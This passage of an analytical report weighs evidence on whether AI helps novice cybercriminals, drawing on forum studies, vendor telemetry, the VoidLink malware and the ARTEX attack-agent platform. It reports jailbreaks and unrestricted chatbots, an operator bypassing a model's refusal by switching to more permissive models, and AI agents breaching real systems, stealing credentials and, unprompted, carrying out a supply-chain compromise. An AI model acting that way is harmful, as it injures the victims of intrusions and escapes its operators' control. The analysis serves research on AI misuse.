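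Two finds on XSS, a top-tier Russian-language forum, are harder for Hutchins to dismiss. One member posted a "clipper", which redirects cryptocurrency payments by replacing the wallet address a victim has copied with the attacker's. It was written in C#, a common language for Windows software, and a preliminary analysis suggested that it worked. Recorded Future's analysts got ChatGPT to produce a similar program without a refusal, but they were professionals, and the skill of the member who posted the clipper is unknown.

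Another XSS member shared an infostealer that he said ChatGPT had written, and several other criminals said they had used the code to develop their own malware. He called it Python, but it appeared to be PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows. He may not have understood the code if he confused the two languages, which makes him a better candidate than USDoD for a beginner who obtained useful malware. But Recorded Future did not report testing the code, and its only evidence that other criminals used it is their own claims.

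Recorded Future could count only what criminals chose to post. Check Point Research acknowledges in its *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) that the more capable criminals leave far fewer traces on open forums.

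## Later measurements: forum data, telemetry and recovered files

### Three years of forum threads

Recorded Future counted references to ChatGPT less than two months after its release, when few criminals had had time to do much with it. Hughes and colleagues studied three years of discussion. They searched the CrimeBB collection for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having AI write a program from plain-language requests with little thought for the code's structure) and kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025.

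The researchers' search terms included "model" and "prompt", so many of these threads barely touch on AI. A program that groups texts by subject found 122 topics, of which eleven concerned AI, and none of the eleven drew more than 100 threads in any month. These counts understate the discussion of AI, because the program left 44 percent of threads unsorted when the researchers checked it on boards devoted to AI. Most of their conclusions come from their own reading. They analysed about 3,200 threads closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

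They found that people with little skill gained little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. Those who benefited could mostly program already, and used AI in place of web searches and cheat sheets. One forum user spent an hour trying ten online scripts for downloading emails and listing their subject lines. None did quite what he wanted, but ChatGPT's version worked the first time. Hutchins had found searching faster in 2023, so this is some evidence that AI later began to save time even on simple scripts. But the script was ordinary software, and another user warned that someone without basic programming knowledge "won't know what part of the code broke".

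Chatbots sold as unrestricted, such as WormGPT, attracted many requests for free access and hardly any reports of success. People who said they had developed one such product admitted, after it was withdrawn, that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Jailbreaks, ways of getting a mainstream model to ignore its restrictions, became hard to find after late 2024 and usually worked for a week at most. Hutchins had expected better filters to hold back unskilled users, and he seems to have been partly right.

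AI made more difference to schemes that depend on volume, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. Forum users were still teaching one another to sell e-books written by ChatGPT, as they had in January 2023. Such schemes often earned only a few hundred dollars a week, far less than some sellers had boasted of making then.

Part of the case that beginners have not succeeded in making malware with AI is the absence of forum posts showing a reliable way to do it. Hughes and colleagues expected to see such methods if they existed, because anyone who could show one would gain status and customers. They concede that successful users may keep quiet, and in their own data, discussion of mass-producing articles for spam sites faded as the method apparently matured. But people had shared strategies and reported successes before that discussion died down, and the researchers saw no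 such phase for malware.

Hughes and colleagues later added data up to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. From January 2026, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for coding, much as the software industry was doing. Most wanted help with generic code, and many newcomers complained that they could not get anything useful. The researchers concluded that vibe coding had been widely adopted in the underground, "but again only effectively by already-skilled players". Members who finished and announced projects often complained that they could not make money from them.

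A language model had picked out 548 of those 575 threads. In the earlier data, the researchers had found that this method greatly exaggerated how much of the discussion was about vibe coding. This bias makes the 2026 sample a poor guide to how common AI coding is, but it should have made successful beginners easier to find. A more serious limitation is that CrimeBB covers forums anyone can join but omits invitation-only groups and private chats.

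### Where AI comes up in a fraud

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of fraud lead forum users to discuss AI. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a dark web forum modelled on Reddit. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud: building technical tools, acquiring stolen data, sharing techniques, forging identities, exploiting banks, and laundering the proceeds. Then they searched for 32 AI-related terms.

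Only 1,102 posts and comments (0.3 percent) matched. The hacking community accounted for 682 of them (62 percent), while the bank fraud community had three and the laundering community had five. Those two communities had just under 5 percent of all the posts and comments, so they would have had about 52 matches between them if AI had come up equally often everywhere.

The monthly rate of mentions rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release. But mentions don't measure use, because a complaint about ChatGPT counts as much as a working method, and a money launderer can use AI without saying so. Sundriyal and colleagues could not tell whether AI is of little use in the last two stages, has not reached them yet, or is used there but not discussed.

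They did not measure anyone's skill either, so the study provides little evidence about whether beginners gained. It is more relevant to harm, because criminals make their money at the end of an attack, and AI may add few victims if it helps mainly with the technical work at the start.

### Malware on protected computers

Hughes and colleagues are wary of case studies from security vendors, who they say have "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon". They add that vendors generally don't share the underlying data, and that an eye-catching case may be an experiment that never causes harm at scale. Unit 42's August 2026 analysis is harder to accuse of exaggeration, because it found very little AI malware on customers' computers. But the results still make Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, look good, because its products reportedly blocked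 every sample that reached a customer.

Unit 42 collected 405 files with some link to AI, drawing on its own analysis system, VirusTotal and published research. It then searched for them in telemetry from customers' computers and found 12, or 3 percent. Many of the others were proofs of concept or copies that organisations had submitted to test their own defences. Some of the ransomware directed payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could recover the money.

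The 3 percent is not AI's share of malware in circulation. Unit 42 looked for files with a visible connection to AI, so it would have missed malware that a model wrote without leaving a trace. It also included files that only used an AI brand name, such as cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in their names. The telemetry comes from the computers of one vendor's customers, who are probably better protected than most people, and it runs only from December 2024 to June 2025, too early to include HONESTCUE or VoidLink.

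The twelve files belong to five malware families. Most are versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several researchers believe a language model partly wrote. Unit 42 reports seven FunkSec variants in its text but lists eight in its table, and only eight brings the total to twelve. The other files have looser links to AI. One, a fake recipe application, reached more than 50 organisations, the widest spread of the twelve, and Unit 42 treats it as a case of attackers exploiting AI's popularity. Unit 42 included another because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-branded bait.

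FunkSec's developer compiled the variants within six days in January 2025, which Unit 42 takes as a sign of AI assistance. This speed is weak evidence on its own, since the variants share most of their code and a programmer can rebuild one program several times in a week without AI.

Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) cites FunkSec as an example of AI-generated malware from inexperienced criminals. By that account, it is close to what the OPWNAI posts had predicted, since people with little experience used AI to help make ransomware that reached real organisations. Palo Alto's products stopped it on the computers in Unit 42's data, but that data doesn't show what happened on less protected ones. It is also unclear what the same people could have done with rented ransomware.

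Check Point wrote that, until VoidLink, the clearest evidence of AI-driven activity came from less sophisticated operations, which had "not meaningfully raised the risk beyond regular attacks". Three years earlier, the company had warned of less skilled attackers launching attacks effortlessly.

### VoidLink and the files its developer exposed

Check Point's analysts first took VoidLink for the work of a well-resourced team. They then found source code, plans and test results that its developer had left in an open directory on a server. The files showed that one person had probably directed the project, using a coding agent called TRAE SOLO.

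The developer began in late November 2025 by giving the agent a description of the intended design and a small body of existing code, and had it draw up a development plan rather than asking for malware straight away. The plan included coding rules, schedules and tests for three imaginary teams. The agent then wrote the program in stages, each ending with testable code. By 4 December, VoidLink worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point's researchers gave the recovered plans to the same development tool and got code that resembled the original.

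The plan allowed 30 weeks for work that took about one. This does not mean that AI made the developer 30 times faster, because a model wrote the schedule, no human team ever tried to follow it, and the developer did not start from nothing. The number of lines does not measure quality either. The analysts' initial mistake is better evidence, because these specialists attributed to a team what one person had produced with an agent.

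Check Point Research wrote in its March 2026 digest that VoidLink's developer combined deep security knowledge with a disciplined way of working, whereas most forum members typed requests for malware as if into a search engine. It added that capable criminals leave fewer traces on forums. This helps reconcile VoidLink with the CrimeBB findings, since forum data may describe ordinary users well but miss the people who gain most from AI.

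Telemetry would not have revealed AI's role in VoidLink either. Check Point now advises analysts to assume that AI may have helped with any malware. This assumption is sensible for defenders, but it cannot be used to count AI-made malware because it applies to every sample.

A ransomware group called The Gentlemen also used AI to save time. THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers* (2026) reports that the group built a management tool in three days with AI's help. But one member warned the others that "you still need to understand what you are doing".

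### ARTEX and agents in live attacks

Check Point Research made a stronger claim in its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), published on 14 July. The report describes AI doing hands-on work during intrusions, including a criminal breach of several Mexican government agencies, and says the practice has spread to ordinary cybercriminals. Lotem Finkelstein, who heads the research team, said in Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* (2026) that the "expertise barrier" between capable attackers and the rest "is disappearing". According to Defense One (2026), another Check Point executive thought the change did not yet amount to fully autonomous hacking.

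Hughes and colleagues, whose data ended four days before that report appeared, still found beginners struggling. Both accounts can be true, because forum members mostly asked AI for code, which they then had to run, repair and find a use for. An agent that carries out the intrusion itself gives the user fewer chances to make mistakes.

The most complete evidence of criminals using such agents comes from ARTEX, an open-source platform for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). ARTEX connects language models to agents that plan tests, run hacking tools and record what they find. Its developer withdrew the code in October 2026, after attackers used it against South Korean banks, but copies remained available.

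Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identified 2,557 systems that had hosted the platform, 1,608 of them live and publicly accessible at the time. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that the security company Intezer later found 8,427 control panels exposed to the internet between 1 June and 24 November, 90 percent of which first appeared after the developer withdrew the code.

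These counts are of installations, many of which belong to researchers and professional testers. Intezer counted internet addresses, so a panel that moved to a new server appears twice. Half the panels stayed reachable for eight days or less, which could mean that many users were only trying out the software. But none of the counts can include panels hidden behind firewalls. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* describes a survey of more than 1,400 exposed installations, at least a tenth of which ran alongside other malicious tools. Even those installations may not have been used in attacks, since professional testers use many of the same tools as criminals.

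The proven attacks come from a much smaller set of ten installations that Check Point found, whose operators had accidentally exposed their full databases, including their instructions to the agents and what the agents did next. Gibson (2026), in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, reports that the agents broke into real systems and obtained credentials for cloud services. One agent, without anyone suggesting it, carried out a supply chain compromise, an attack that reaches victims through software or services they trust.

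Operators often set a goal and did little more than check on progress. One campaign against cryptocurrency services had 292 objectives, and the agents exchanged 400,791 messages and recorded 230 findings without further prompting, but the campaign earned no money. The agents sometimes mistook a successful response from a service for a theft of cryptocurrency. A user who understood those services might have noticed the error.

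Restrictions on the models had limited effect. In the databases Check Point examined, only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused requests, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. Restrictions may have slowed down the forum users in CrimeBB, but they do less when an operator can switch to a capable alternative by changing a setting.

Hughes and colleagues imagined a future they called the "Stand-Alone Complex", in which criminals could buy the work of a whole gang as a largely automated package. ARTEX automates much of the intrusion, but the cryptocurrency campaign suggests that it does not automate making money from it. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that such platforms lower the skill needed for an attack. The exposed databases partly support this, because they show attacks that needed very few instructions. They do not show how skilled the people giving those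 instructions were, or whether those people could have carried out the same attacks by hand.

### Novices with and without AI

Answering that would require comparing similar people with and without AI. The UK trial by Aguirre and colleagues did this, but its results were mostly inconclusive. The trial also ended in January 2026, just as forum members began adopting Claude in large numbers and months before ARTEX spread.

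In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten security professionals and seven AI agents look for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The experiment included no novices, so it cannot measure how much AI helps them. But as agents get better at working alone, the skill of the person starting them matters less, so such tests are now more relevant to novices than they were when users had to assemble ChatGPT's code themselves.

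Outside the laboratory, the best evidence that AI makes novices more capable attackers is Fadilpašić's report of a newcomer who breached 14 companies with its help. It is one case, and nobody knows how far the same person would have got with ready-made tools, but the forum threads Check Point reported in January 2023 included no unskilled attacker whose AI-assisted attacks had worked on real victims.
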